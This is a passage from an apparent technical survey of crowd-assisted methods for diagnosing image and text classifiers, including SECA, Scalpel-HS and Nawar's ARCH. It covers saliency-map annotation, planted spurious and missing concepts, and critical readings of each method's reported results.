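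The methods also had different aims. For the vehicles, SECA looked for features that separate ambulances from moving vans, while ACE, as Soilis points out, looked for features that make the model choose "ambulance" out of 1,000 classes. The maps highlighted something black in 83% of the ambulance pictures and 75% of the van pictures. That gives a V of only 0.09, but black may still help to distinguish ambulances from other classes, such as goldfish. ACE gave black the maximum score, and the fact that SECA did not report it does not prove ACE wrong.

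Soilis ran ACE with the minimum settings its creators suggest, and more pictures or finer groups might have improved its results. More importantly, the published comparison leaves out the pictures with added text, where the right answer was known. It covers the pedestrians without text, the fish and the vehicles, where the authors had to judge for themselves which list was better.

SECA's concepts come with names, and a developer can combine them. These practical advantages do not depend on anyone's judgement of the patches. SECA has not been shown to describe the model more accurately than ACE, which is itself an old baseline. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), for instance, presents a newer automatic method that shows where in a picture the model recognises a given concept. A new comparison could use the annotated pictures in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision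 models* (2023).

### Association and cause

In the pictures with added dates and cities, "coat" also passed the significance test, with a V of 0.19. Annotators had recorded a coat in 13% of the women's pictures and 2% of the men's. The model could determine the label from the added text alone, without using coats. Annotators included the coats because they were next to the text.

The cut-off at 0.2 narrowly removed the coat, but it would not help with the invented shark model. Suppose that model labels a picture "shark" based only on whether it contains a grey fin. Saliency maps are imprecise and fins are usually surrounded by water, so workers find water highlighted in 80 of the 100 pictures with a fin and in 20 of the 100 without, the same counts as before. Water then has a V of 0.6 and passes the cut-off, even though it has no influence on the model.

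*CHIME*, a later thesis by Biswas that borrows SECA's annotation step, compares this to a barometer. A barometer's reading correlates with rain because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle does not change the weather. The thesis adds that even a correctly drawn box can mislead. If a model has learned that white objects mean "bathroom", it may call a bedroom with a white bed a bathroom. A worker who sees the bed highlighted will type "bed", although the colour caused the prediction.

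The developer would settle such questions with an intervention, replacing only the water in the shark pictures with sand and running the model again. If the model still labels every picture "shark", it did not need the water. If some labels change, the number of changes shows how much the water mattered. Adding water to pictures of other fish would show whether water alone is enough to produce the label, and painting the bed blue would separate the effect of the bed from that of its colour.

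Workers can test whether a model relies on water by having it classify the same picture with and without the water. This is easier than testing a drug, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it. The edits need to be good, since replacing the water with a clumsy patch of sand might change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to water. A sensible control is an equally large edit to a part of the picture that the saliency map did not highlight.

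Biswas suggests inserting concepts into randomly chosen pictures, but only as future work. CHIME itself leaves the pictures alone and estimates effects from the workers' annotations. It draws a graph of which concepts might influence which others, then uses linear regression to compare pictures that are alike in other respects:

effect of *X* = average over *Z* of (expected prediction with *X*, given *Z* − expected prediction without *X*, given *Z*)

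*X* is the concept in question, *Z* is the other concepts that could distort the comparison, and the prediction counts as 1 for the class and 0 otherwise. In the shark example, *X* is water and *Z* is the fin. The model predicts "shark" for every picture with a fin and for none without one, whether or not water is highlighted. The estimated effect of water is therefore zero, which is correct.

The statement is correct only because someone recorded the fin. If the workers had drawn one box around the fin and the sea and typed "water", the regression would have attributed the effect to the water. Biswas's own results also give reason for caution, because the estimated effect of a dog on the label "mantis" was 1.27, and a probability cannot change by more than 1.

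To check the estimates, Biswas downloaded pictures of the concepts with the strongest and weakest estimated effects on each class. If the estimates were right, the model would predict the class more often for the strong concepts. This held in only 38% to 57% of cases, averaged over the different set-ups, depending on the model and on how the graph was drawn. Biswas partly blames the image search, which returned colour charts for queries such as "colour green". But a new picture differs in more than the concept, so even a clean search would not have isolated the concept's effect. A developer with a list of concepts from SECA could test the top ones more directly by editing a few dozen pictures.

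## How do people specify what a model should have learned?

SECA's workers name only what a saliency map highlights, so its table can show that a model relies on chairs to recognise conference rooms, but not that it overlooks ovens in kitchens. To find concepts the model has missed, someone first has to list the ones it should use.

Scalpel-HS, the pipeline from the mislabelled kitchen example, gets this list from crowd workers. Some workers say what matters for recognising the scene in a picture, others describe the picture's saliency map, and a program compares the two sets of answers.

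### Two descriptions of the same picture

Workers start from a scene graph that a program extracts from each picture. The graph lists the objects the program detects and the relations between them. The relations matter because the same object can appear in different rooms. For example, a sink suggests a kitchen if it is next to an oven, but a bathroom if it is next to a mirror.

The extracted list is a rough draft. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues give the extraction program's performance as 33% for objects and 59% for relations, so workers have plenty to correct. Their task has four main steps:

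1. Mark each extracted object or relation as right or wrong.
2. Rate how relevant it is to recognising the scene, on a slider from 1 to 20.
3. Add anything important that is missing, by typing its name and drawing a box around it.
4. Pick the smallest set of relations, and the smallest set of objects, that would be enough to identify the scene.

On the project's companion site, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also have workers confirm that the picture's label is correct.

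In the fourth step, workers choose a minimum set because they can easily rate everything as fairly relevant. They must decide, for example, whether the carpet is still needed once the bed is on the list. However, some pictures have several minimum sets. If either the oven or the stove is enough to identify a kitchen, a worker who picks the oven will leave out the stove, even though a model could correctly rely on the stove.

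In the parallel task, workers describe the saliency map much as they do for SECA, but they also record relations and rate how relevant each highlighted thing is to the scene. No worker could do both tasks, so that what they learned in one would not influence their answers in the other.

Suppose the workers expect an oven, a fridge and a counter in a kitchen, and the saliency map highlights a counter, a glass and a door. The oven and fridge are missing from what the model used, and the glass and door are candidates for spurious concepts. Scalpel-HS writes each fault as a triple of the true class, the concept and the wrong prediction. A plus sign marks a spurious concept and a minus sign a missing one:

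- (conference room, +sofa, living room) means that the model called a conference room a living room because it focused on a sofa.
- (kitchen, −oven, conference room) means that the model called a kitchen a conference room because it missed the oven.

### From a few hundred pictures to thousands

Describing every picture in this detail would take far too long, so a program picks representatives. It turns each picture into a list of numbers that reflects both its appearance and the names in its scene graph. If the developer can afford *B* pictures, the program looks for the *B* representatives that minimise

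total distance = sum, over all pictures, of (1 − cosine similarity to the picture's representative)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a low total means every picture has a close match among the representatives. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets found so far.

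Each representative stands for a group of similar pictures. After workers explain an error on a representative, the program flags any other picture in the group if the model's confidence on it is above a threshold. A few hundred descriptions can therefore cover a whole test set. However, the method relies on similar pictures failing for similar reasons, and no person looks at most of the flagged pictures.

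### Nine planted faults

To test the pipeline, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on 60,000 pictures from the Places collection. The pictures showed nine kinds of indoor scene, including kitchens, bedrooms, hospital rooms and kindergartens. The test pictures came from Places and from a second collection, MIT67, whose pictures differ somewhat from those used in training.

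The researchers planted nine faults by changing which pictures the networks were trained on. For three spurious concepts, they removed pictures containing the concept from every class except one. If beds appear only in bedrooms during training, the network will tend to label a hospital room with a bed as a bedroom. For six missing concepts, they removed pictures containing the concept from the class it should indicate. A network trained without pictures of ovens in kitchens doesn't learn that ovens suggest kitchens.

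Workers described 300 pictures from each collection. The measures of success were precision, the share of flagged pictures that really were confident errors, and recall, the share of all confident errors that the program flagged. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best earlier method was the bandit search that Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues had designed.

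| Type of fault | Network and test pictures | F1, bandit search | F1, Scalpel-HS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious concept | ResNet, Places | 0.472 | 0.648 | 37% |
| Spurious concept | ResNet, MIT67 | 0.509 | 0.616 | 21% |
| Spurious concept | DenseNet, Places | 0.480 | 0.787 | 64% |
| Spurious concept | DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.402 | 0.620 | 54% |
| Missing concept | ResNet, Places | 0.589 | 0.604 | 3% |
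| Missing concept | ResNet, MIT67 | 0.422 | 0.522 | 24% |
| Missing concept | DenseNet, Places | 0.597 | 0.624 | 5% |
| Missing concept | DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.340 | 0.480 | 41% |

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report a gain of 31%, the average of the last column. The gain averages about 44% for spurious concepts but 18% for missing ones, with hardly any gain for missing concepts on Places. The lower gain for missing concepts weakens the case for the method, since its selling point is that it finds what the model failed to learn.

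The paper also says that Scalpel-HS did best in every setting and on every metric, which its results contradict. For missing concepts with ResNet on Places, Scalpel-HS had a recall of 0.525, against 0.634 for the bandit search. In one other case, a simple method that picks the pictures least like the training data had slightly higher precision (0.663 against 0.653). Those figures for the simple method may be a copying mistake, because they are identical to the ones listed for the other network and the other type of fault. Sharifi Noorian's (2025) dissertation, *From Recognition to Understanding*, includes this work and repeats the claim unchanged.

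The comparison also measures effort by the number of pictures rather than by working time. The bandit search needs one label per picture, which often takes seconds, while Scalpel-HS puts each picture through two tasks that involve drawing boxes, typing names and moving sliders. A developer with a fixed number of worker hours could collect many more labels than descriptions, so Scalpel-HS's advantage per hour must be smaller than the table suggests and could disappear.

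What the developer gets for the extra work is an explanation of each error and a way to extend it to other pictures. With 300 pictures described, the pipeline reached a recall of over 60% on Places and 42% on MIT67. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues calculate that it detected two to three times as many errors as there were annotated pictures. (They give the size of the Places test set as 1,000, but also describe 300 pictures as 3% of it, so the true size was presumably nearer 10,000.)

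### The faults it missed

A further test asked whether the pipeline had identified the planted cause of each error. The F1 scores for ResNet varied enormously.

| Planted fault | Places | MIT67 |
|---|---|---|
| Person taken as a sign of a kindergarten | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Bed taken as a sign of a bedroom | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Chair taken as a sign of a conference room | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Oven missed in a kitchen | 0.44 | 0.54 |
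| Sink missed in a bathroom | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Wine glass missed in a dining room | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Sofa missed in a living room | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Woman at a table missed in a conference room | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Boy wearing a shirt missed in a kindergarten | 0.12 | 0.59 |

The pipeline's poor result on the chair fault is easy to excuse, since that fault caused only 9 errors on Places and 13 on MIT67. Missing the woman at a table is more serious, because that fault caused 207 errors on MIT67 and the pipeline found about 5% of them. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues are generous in counting every fault except the chair on MIT67 as successfully exposed.

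One possible reason is that few people would say a conference room needs a woman at a table. Workers can report a concept as missing only if they expected it, and this one came from a list of frequent concepts rather than from anyone's idea of a conference room. This can't be the whole explanation, because the boy in a shirt is just as odd and the pipeline did much better with that concept on MIT67. Both faults are also relations between two things, which are harder to extract and describe than a single object such as a sofa.

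The bed raises a different problem because it is good evidence for a bedroom, and most people would put it at the top of the list. The model is at fault only when it relies on the bed so heavily that it ignores everything else in a hospital room, and the program can't infer this from a relevance score of 20 for "bed".

The pipeline also found faults that nobody had planted. ResNet classified a hospital room as a bathroom because of a sink and counter, and misclassified a kitchen as a bathroom after missing the oven and counter. Such explanations let the pipeline detect 19% more errors from spurious concepts and 38% more from missing concepts. The explanations are plausible, but because these faults were not planted, there is no known answer to check them against.

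### How much the expectations added

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also ran the pipeline with parts of the human work removed. With 300 pictures, the two human tasks together improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version without any workers. Adding the expectations to a version that used only the descriptions of saliency maps improved precision and recall by about 5% each. Most of the gain in precision therefore came from describing saliency maps, the task that SECA already had. The expectations helped precision most when workers had described few pictures.

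A five per cent improvement in finding erroneous pictures is small for a second round of crowd work, but a developer may care more about the explanation. Without the expectations, the report on the kitchen would mention a chair and a ceiling but not the oven. No experiment in the paper tested whether knowing about the oven helps developers repair a model.

The ratings can also mislead when a program uses them as a standard. *Towards a Safer and More Reliable Selective Classifier* (Chen, 2022) reused the expectations task to build a filter that rejects predictions made for the wrong reasons. The filter needed a list of proper features for each of seven kinds of room. Chen averaged each object's relevance ratings, intending to keep the objects that averaged above 10. But "room" and "wall" scored highly in many classes because workers had rated relations such as "oven in room", and each relation's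 rating counted toward both of its objects.

To deal with these, Chen added a measure from text search called tf-idf. In its usual form it is

score = frequency of the object in the class × log(number of classes / number of classes containing the object)

An object that appears in all seven kinds of room scores zero, since log(7/7) = 0. The final lists combined objects that had high ratings with objects that had high scores. The bedroom list was bed, lampshade, couple, cats, banner and post. The kitchen list included an oven and a stove but also "person" and "kid", and it had no fridge, although that was Chen's own first example of a kitchen feature.

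The cats probably got onto the list of what a model *should* use because they appeared in some bedroom pictures and hardly anywhere else. If so, the list reflected a coincidence in the picture collection, which is what it was meant to guard against. In 27% of the pictures in one of Chen's datasets and 19% in the other, none of the objects that the saliency map highlighted was on the list. The model may have relied on the wrong things in those pictures, or the list may have been too short.

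### Rating what the model already uses

A cheaper way to collect expectations is to show workers the features a model relies on and ask whether each one makes sense. Liu, Guo and Mahmud (2021) did this in *When and Why does a Model Fail?* for a model that labels short texts as positive, negative or neutral.

Their program removed one word at a time from the training texts and measured the change in the model's answer:

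importance of a word for a class = average, over all texts with the word, of |probability of the class without the word − probability with it|

It assigned each word to the class with the largest change. Crowd workers then saw the 2,000 most important words that it had assigned to "positive" or "negative", each with a dictionary definition, and rated how much they agreed with each assignment on a five-point scale. Five native speakers judged each word, and the job took an hour.

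At least three workers gave the same answer on 1,725 words, and they judged that the model had learned 161 of these wrongly. The model treated "netflix", "kashmir" and "midterm" as negative and the restaurant chains "panera" and "popeyes" as positive. Some of the 161 may instead be measurement errors, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. A word that lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.4 and raises those of the other two classes by 0.2 each would count as positive.

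The next step used the 161 words to find texts that the model had probably mislabelled. For each text the program calculated

error score = contribution of the wrongly learned words / contribution of all words that support the prediction

The model labelled "Panera gives me diarrhea" as positive. "Panera" contributed 0.576 to that answer and "gives" contributed 0.046, so the score, which is the share contributed by "Panera", is 0.576/0.622, or about 0.93. For "Panera is good", the score is only 0.50, because "good" is a legitimate reason for the same answer and also contributes to it.

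On a standard set of tweets, 932 texts contained at least one of the wrongly learned words. At the loosest setting, the program flagged 455 of them, and the model was wrong on 67.7% of those. At a strict setting, the model was wrong on 85.9% of the flagged texts. These rates are less impressive than they look, because the model was right on only 46.3% of the whole set, so about 54% of texts picked at random would also be errors. Liu and colleagues also compared their method with picking the model's least confident answers. Among the top 100 texts, 82% of those picked by their method were errors, compared with 71% for the least confident answers. Among the top 400, the two methods were nearly equal.

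The method caught confident errors, which the simple method would miss. The model's confidence was above 0.7 in about 40% of the errors flagged at the strict setting. Workers judge words quickly. However, they see only words that the model already uses, so they can find wrong concepts but not missing ones. If the model had ignored "diarrhea", workers would not have been shown the word.

### Judging a picture against others

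Asking workers to compare pictures can help them avoid concepts that are relevant but don't separate the classes. Someone comparing a bedroom with a hospital room has to look for a difference other than the bed, since both rooms have one. In Flock, a method Chen describes, workers see one picture from each of two classes, say which belongs to the class in question, and explain why. A program groups the explanations, and more workers choose the best wording for each group. A later version, AdaFlock, concentrates each new round on the examples that the classifier still gets wrong. Another approach shows workers three pictures and asks for a feature that two of them share.

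*Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) also uses comparison, but to judge whether a picture is unusual for its class. The worker sees the picture beside three sets of others: similar-looking pictures from any class, pictures chosen to represent the range of its class, and random pictures from its class. The worker rates it on a seven-point scale from highly typical to highly atypical and, if it is atypical, picks reasons from a list of 20.

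The researchers and crowd workers judged 10,000 pictures that a program had selected as probably unusual, and found 1,925 of them atypical. In a sample of 220 of these, the most common reason was that the object appeared in an unusual setting, such as a muffin in a glass (60%). In 36%, the picture was of a different kind from the rest of the class, such as a doll instead of a person.

These judgements predicted errors fairly well. Three commercial image services, allowed five guesses per picture, were right on an average of 27% of the typical pictures and 18% of the atypical ones. Three models that the researchers trained scored 56% to 64% on typical pictures and 23% to 43% on atypical ones. A developer could use such ratings before choosing a model, since they don't depend on any model's output.

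Judgments of how typical a picture is reveal less about a model's reasons. One model recognised canoes by the water around them, which worked on typical pictures of canoes but led it to label a surfer "canoe". It also correctly labelled a picture of a small helicopter against smoke "firefighter", because it had learned to look for smoke. People had marked that picture as atypical because it showed no fire engine or individual firefighter. Atypical pictures are a good place to look for faults, but a model can also label typical pictures correctly for the wrong reason, so someone still has to read the saliency maps.

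It is also unclear how much the comparison pictures helped. In an experiment with 50 workers per group, those who saw all three sets were the most accurate on average, but they took longer, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes these workers as significantly better in both quality and speed. It also concludes that people who rely on their own experience have a limited view of what is unusual. That may well be true, but the experiment couldn't test it because every group saw comparison pictures of some kind.

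### What people forget to mention

The simplest method is to give people the name of a class and ask them to list its features. Psychologists have done this for decades and know the lists are far too short. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, give the example of a long neck. Most people list it for giraffes and swans but little else. If asked directly, though, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks.

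To measure the gap, the researchers had 50 people list features for 786 kinds of object, with each person seeing up to 75. This produced about 20 features per object. Two language models then checked every object against some 8,200 of the features that people had listed for any object, which raised the total to about 700 per object. Some of the additions must be mistakes, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge, and a larger group would have listed more features, since at most about five people described each object. Even so, the difference is too large for these two factors to explain most of it.

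Much of what people leave out would not help with diagnosis. For example, people can recognise a cello without knowing that it has a long neck. People tend to mention what sets a thing apart, which is close to the information a pipeline needs. But a model may have to separate classes that the person was not thinking of. Someone describing a bathroom might not mention that it has no bed, or that the sink is near a mirror, until they see a hospital room with a sink.

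Developers who write the list of requirements themselves have similar blind spots. Checking a model's behaviour against such a list is common in language processing, but *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) points out that these lists mostly come from what particular researchers know, which makes them incomplete and biased. People using a tool that suggests new tests based on earlier ones tend to stay close to their first tests.

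A ready-made list, as in Scalpel-HS, helps with some of this, since recognising a relevant object is easier than recalling it. But the list directs workers' attention to the objects the extraction program found. If the program misses the oven, a worker has to notice the omission, type a name and draw a box. The experiment with planted faults gives little evidence of how often workers do so, because the researchers chose those faults from the concepts that occurred most often in the pictures.

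People also disagree. When Suresh and colleagues had at least five people judge whether a feature was true of an object, the answers were split for about 40% of the 10,545 object-feature pairs. These were simple questions about everyday things, such as whether an alligator has ears. Whether a counter is essential to a kitchen is more a matter of opinion. Sharifi Noorian's dissertation lists fatigue and differences between people among the obstacles to using human judgement at scale.

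ARCH combines recall with recognition. One group of workers describes what they expect of a class in general, and a later group checks which of those expectations apply to a particular picture. The later group can therefore look for a recalled concept in every picture, even where no program detected it. This still requires people who know the classes, and Nawar warns that for some tasks that knowledge may not exist.

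## How does a complete diagnosis run, from the first question to the report?

ARCH, which Nawar built for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers a whole diagnosis. Workers name the features that should identify a class, check which of them appear in a particular picture, and only then look at the saliency map. Because workers confirm that an oven, for example, is in the picture before anyone checks whether the map highlights it, readers can tell whether the model overlooked the oven or the picture didn't contain one, which they can't tell from SECA's table.

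ARCH accepts saliency maps made by any method, but it handles only pictures that the model labelled correctly, so it is used to find correct labels that the model gave for the wrong reasons. A session could not include the kitchen that a model labelled as a conference room. Nawar hopes to add such errors in a later version.

Nawar calls a mechanism global if it belongs to a class in general and local if it belongs to one picture. (The thesis shortens "local learned mechanism" to LLM, which has nothing to do with large language models.)

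### One photograph, six operations

Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph "shark". The photograph shows a shark breaking the surface, with its grey head and fin visible and its body under blue water. The photograph and the workers' answers are invented for this example, but the six operations are Nawar's.

The first operation collects global expected mechanisms, and it concerns the class and not the photograph. Workers list combinations of concepts that identify a shark, and give each combination a typicality from 0 to 1. If several workers propose the same combination, the program averages their scores. The developer sets how many mechanisms the list must contain. A short list might look like this:

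| Expected mechanism for "shark" | Typicality |
|---|---|
| Grey fin, grey body and grey head | 0.9 |
| Grey fin and grey head | 0.7 |
| Grey head | 0.5 |

SECA calculates typicality from counts, but in Nawar's thesis a worker judges it, and the thesis is inconsistent about what the worker is judging. Nawar defines typicality as how likely the combination is to appear in a picture. The scores in the experiments can't measure that, because the mechanisms with the highest scores tended to be the longest, and adding elements can't make a combination likelier. Any picture with a fin, a body and a head also has a head. The annotators seem to have scored how sure they would be of the class if they saw all those things. The scores in the table follow that reading.

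In the second operation, workers look at the photograph and say whether it contains each concept. A worker who answers yes draws a box around the concept, or around the leftmost or topmost example if there are several. The program measures agreement as

agreement = larger of (yes answers, no answers) / all answers

If four of five workers see a grey fin, agreement is 0.8, which is enough for a threshold of 0.7. If only three see it, agreement is 0.6 and the program sends the question to more workers. For this photograph, the workers agree that the fin and head are visible and the body is not. The longest mechanism requires the body, so it does not apply here, and the model is not at fault for ignoring the body. The other two mechanisms become local expected mechanisms.

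The third operation repeats the check on the saliency map. Workers say whether the map highlights each concept and, if so, whether it highlights all or only part of the concept. If the map highlights the head but not the fin, the model has satisfied "grey head" but not "grey fin and grey head".

So far, workers have considered only things that somebody expected. In the fourth operation, they say whether the program's record already includes everything the map highlights. In this example it doesn't, because the map also has a bright patch on the sea. In the fifth, they name what is missing, draw a box around it and again say whether the map covers all or part of it. The program keeps a concept if at least half the workers name it. Here they type "blue water", which completes the local learned mechanism, "grey head and blue water, therefore shark".

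In the sixth operation, workers decide whether that mechanism should join the list for sharks in general. If most consider it relevant, they rate its typicality, and the program treats it as an expected mechanism for other pictures too. Otherwise, the report shows it to the developer as an unexpected mechanism the model learned.

This last decision is the hardest of the six. Sharks live in water, so a sensible worker could well accept the mechanism, and the shortcut would then no longer look like a fault. But a developer whose model must recognise sharks on the deck of a fishing boat would want it rejected. Workers also see what the model uses before they judge whether it should, and Sharifi Noorian and colleagues kept their two groups of workers apart to try to prevent this kind of influence.

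People forget mechanisms when they write the first list, and without the sixth operation, a correct mechanism missing from that list would count against the model. In Nawar's experiment with fish, the list of expected mechanisms grew during the session from 22 to 28 for lobsters and from 14 to 19 for sharks. Some additions came from the sixth operation and others from repeating the first.

### Four routes through the questions

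With dozens of expected mechanisms and hundreds of pictures, the second and third operations produce many questions. ARCH offers four workflows, which differ in how they go through these questions.

| Workflow | Checking the picture | Checking the map | What it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per mechanism | One mechanism at a time | One mechanism at a time | Nothing on the list |
| Shortcut per mechanism | One at a time, highest typicality first | The same, until the model satisfies one | Every mechanism ranked below that one |
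| All concepts | All distinct concepts together | All distinct concepts together | The separate round for each mechanism |
| Hybrid | All distinct concepts together | One mechanism at a time, until the model satisfies one | Map checks for mechanisms ranked below that one |

In the all-concepts workflow, workers would answer questions about the shark's fin, body and head in one task, and the program would determine which of the three mechanisms follow from their answers. The shortcut would instead check the mechanisms in order, and would have stopped at "grey fin and grey head" if the map had highlighted the fin as well as the head.

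Stopping there doesn't affect the result for "grey head", because a map that highlights both has highlighted the head. But if "white belly" were further down the list, nobody would check that picture for it. A developer who wants to know how often the model uses each mechanism needs one of the two workflows that cover the whole list.

The workflows can also end early or skip steps. If the workers say the map highlights nothing new, they don't have to name anything. If the learned mechanism is already on the expected list, the sixth operation is unnecessary. If the model satisfies no expected mechanism, the per-mechanism workflow goes directly to naming whatever the map highlights.

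Nawar recommends the all-concepts workflow for a first session because it finished fastest in every simulation. The program sends out pictures in batches. For a quick impression of the whole model, Nawar suggests mixing classes within a batch, so that the first few batches cover several classes.

The choice of workflow made little difference to the findings on fish. The session ended with between about 50 and 58 expected mechanisms, depending on the workflow, and the satisfaction scores were identical. Nawar says this was to be expected because the model was the same each time, but it is still surprising, since a workflow that skips mechanisms should have fewer pictures on which to judge them, and that could easily change the scores. The program may have filled the gaps with answers it already had, but the thesis doesn't explain.

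### Fridge or fridge door

The developer also decides how much detail to ask for. At the class level, the mechanisms for "kitchen" consist of things such as an oven, a sink and a fridge. At the lower level, which is the most detailed ARCH offers, the fridge also needs a mechanism, and workers check for parts such as its door and handle.

The lower level addresses an ambiguity in the third operation. If a map highlights only the handle, a worker asked about the fridge may reasonably answer "partially". The developer can't tell from that answer whether the model can recognise a fridge or would respond to any long metal handle. Checking the parts separately helps the developer distinguish the two cases.

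It also multiplies the number of questions, because every concept on the list can have several parts. Nawar advises developers to start at the class level, find out roughly how many parts there are, and then decide whether they can afford the rest.

### What the developer gets back

For each picture, the report shows the expected mechanisms that apply, the learned mechanism and the boxes that workers drew. It then combines the pictures in each class. The most useful of the combined figures is the satisfaction rate:

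satisfaction rate = pictures where the mechanism applies and the model satisfies it / pictures where the mechanism applies

Suppose a session uses 50 photographs of sharks. Workers find a grey head in 32 of them, and the saliency map highlights the head in 19 of those. The satisfaction rate for "grey head" is 19/32, or about 59%. The other 18 photographs don't count because the model could not have used a grey head that wasn't visible.

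Nawar reports this same 59% for the fish model, but the thesis gives only percentages, so the counts of 32 and 19 are invented. With only 32 pictures, the usual 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Even if all 50 pictures had shown a grey head, the margin would still be about 14 points.

The rate is also easy to misread. In the photograph of the shark breaking the surface, the map highlighted both the head and the water, and as Nawar describes the third operation, the head alone is enough to satisfy "grey head". A rate of 59% could therefore include many pictures in which the model relied on the water too. (Nawar isn't entirely consistent here, and elsewhere describes a mixture of background and animal as something the model used "instead of" the expected mechanisms.)

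The developer has to look at the mechanism shares to see what else the model used. A mechanism's share is the number of times the model used it, divided by the number of times it used any mechanism for that class. If each of the 50 pictures has one learned mechanism, and 12 of them have "grey head and blue water", its share is 24%. The report can also list replacements, the mechanisms the model used where it failed to satisfy an expected one.

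A counter-example is a picture where an expected mechanism applies but the model does not satisfy it. The invented photograph is a counter-example to "grey fin and grey head", and a developer could open it to see what went wrong. This standard is harsh, because the model did use the head. Nawar also describes a more lenient rule, which counts a failure only for the applicable mechanism with the highest typicality, and only if the model satisfies none of the others. Under that rule, the photograph is not a counter-example to any mechanism.

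The last output, plausibility, is meant to help the developer judge whether a mechanism makes sense given what the model does. It takes into account how often people failed to propose the mechanism, how often it applied to a picture and the model used it, and how often the model used it although nobody expected it. Nawar gives no formula for combining these counts and does not discuss any plausibility scores in the results, so it is unclear how a developer would use one.

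### A model that learned from backgrounds

Nawar tested ARCH without workers. Annotators prepared a list of mechanisms for each class in advance, and recorded what each picture contained and what its map highlighted. A simulator then answered ARCH's questions from these records. For the main experiments, it simulated a single expert who answered every yes/no question correctly but supplied only 60% of the expected mechanisms on the list. Nawar separately simulated workers who make mistakes, mainly to see how many workers a session would need.

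The results therefore show what ARCH would report if its workers saw everything that the annotators saw. Real workers may miss some of it, especially when deciding whether a coloured blur on a saliency map covers a fin. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) investigates this judgement and how it depends on the map's characteristics and display. The simulator did not model these effects.

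The first model distinguished tench, sharks and lobsters. Nawar had chosen its pictures so that tench typically appeared on grass, sharks in water and lobsters on restaurant plates. If the model relied on these backgrounds, ARCH should report low satisfaction rates and learned mechanisms containing many background features.

| Expected mechanism | How often the model satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Shark: grey fin, grey body and grey head | Never |
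| Shark: grey fin and grey head | 28% |
| Shark: grey head | 59% |
| Shark: grey body | 55% |
| Shark: body, no colour given | Never |
| Lobster: red body, red head and red leg | Applied to no picture |
| Lobster: orange claw | About 60% |
| Lobster: red antenna | About 10% to 17% |

For the tench, the model used only one expected mechanism, a green body. It often used the fish's green and yellow body together with an angler's hands and face instead. For sharks, the most common learned mechanisms were water alone, or water with a fin or part of the head. For lobsters, the model used the plate, the food on it and sometimes the faces of people at the table.

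The report shows that the model had learned a mixture of background and animal. Someone who knew how Nawar had chosen the pictures might guess instead that it had learned to recognise plates and ignore lobsters, which a developer would handle differently. Pictures of lobsters on the seabed would be a good start, but the model might already cope with some of them.

Nawar concludes that the outputs are correct because they match what the biased training should have produced. The match is rather loose, because pictures of sharks in water show both, and the model could have learned from the animal as well as the water. Nobody knows how much it relied on each. The same problem affected SECA's test on fish, but not its test on pedestrian photographs with added text.

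A satisfaction rate of 59% isn't obviously low, either. Nawar suggests that the model relied on the animal when the background was unusual. That may be right, and it would be easy to check by comparing the backgrounds of pictures where the map highlighted the head with the backgrounds of those where it didn't, but the thesis reports no such comparison.

The two rows for the shark's body look contradictory. A grey body is also a body, so a model that satisfies "grey body" 55% of the time should satisfy "body" at least as often in the same pictures. The mismatch is probably because ARCH stores colour as part of a concept, so "body" and "grey body" are separate entries and an annotation of one does not count towards the other. A developer who saw only the row without a colour would wrongly conclude that the model does not use sharks' bodies.

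Nawar also tracked running totals during the fish session, such as the number of learned mechanisms and counter-examples found, and they rose and fell as intended. This is evidence that the program keeps its records properly. Changing the batch size from five pictures to 15 made hardly any difference, but the worker was simulated, so this result doesn't account for boredom.

### Birds that look alike

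The second model had to distinguish ten kinds of bird, and Nawar ran ARCH on five of them, chosen at random. The training was again meant to make the model rely on the wrong features, in this case ones that narrow a bird down to two similar species but don't tell them apart.

The model satisfied few of the expected mechanisms, and hardly any of them in every picture. It did best on the American goldfinch and the bufflehead, a small duck, but it also misclassified many lesser goldfinches as American goldfinches and many hooded mergansers as buffleheads. Nawar thinks the model learned features that both species in each pair share and associated them with only one. A confusion matrix would show these errors without extra work, but ARCH adds a list of the features behind the correct answers.

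For the downy woodpecker, the four expected mechanisms with the highest typicality all had satisfaction rates below 25%, while the next three had rates above 53%. The model had apparently learned only some of the features that identify the bird. For its close relative, the hairy woodpecker, one learned mechanism was "grey sky and green tree", which includes no part of the bird. Another was a red, white and black head, which both woodpeckers have. For the hooded merganser, one learned mechanism combined a grey body with black water.

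The head is an example of a relevant but insufficient feature. A worker who saw it highlighted on a single picture would probably approve. Only someone who knows that the other woodpecker has the same head would recognize the fault, so the diagnosis depends heavily on whether the people who set the typicality scores know both species.

They would also need a way to describe the difference. Birdwatchers separate the two woodpeckers mostly by size and bill length, but colour is the only attribute ARCH can store, so a worker could record that a bill is black but not that it is long. SECA's workers could also enter length. Nawar plans to add other attributes. Until then, ARCH suits classes that differ in colour or in the objects they contain.

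For the birds, Nawar used the lower level of detail, asking about body parts instead of the whole body, and this changed some of the verdicts. The maps often highlighted only the back or the belly, so questions about the whole body would have made the model appear to satisfy mechanisms it had learned only in part. Some of the combinations of parts it used had a typicality below 0.6, which Nawar considers too low to count as expected. Others were above 0.8, so the model had learned some of the parts well.

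The expected mechanism at the lower level can be too strict. If it lists every part of the body, even a sound model will fail to satisfy it, because photographs often show only part of a bird and a person can recognise many species from the head alone. The thesis doesn't report how many of the failures were of this kind.

### A model that nobody had tampered with

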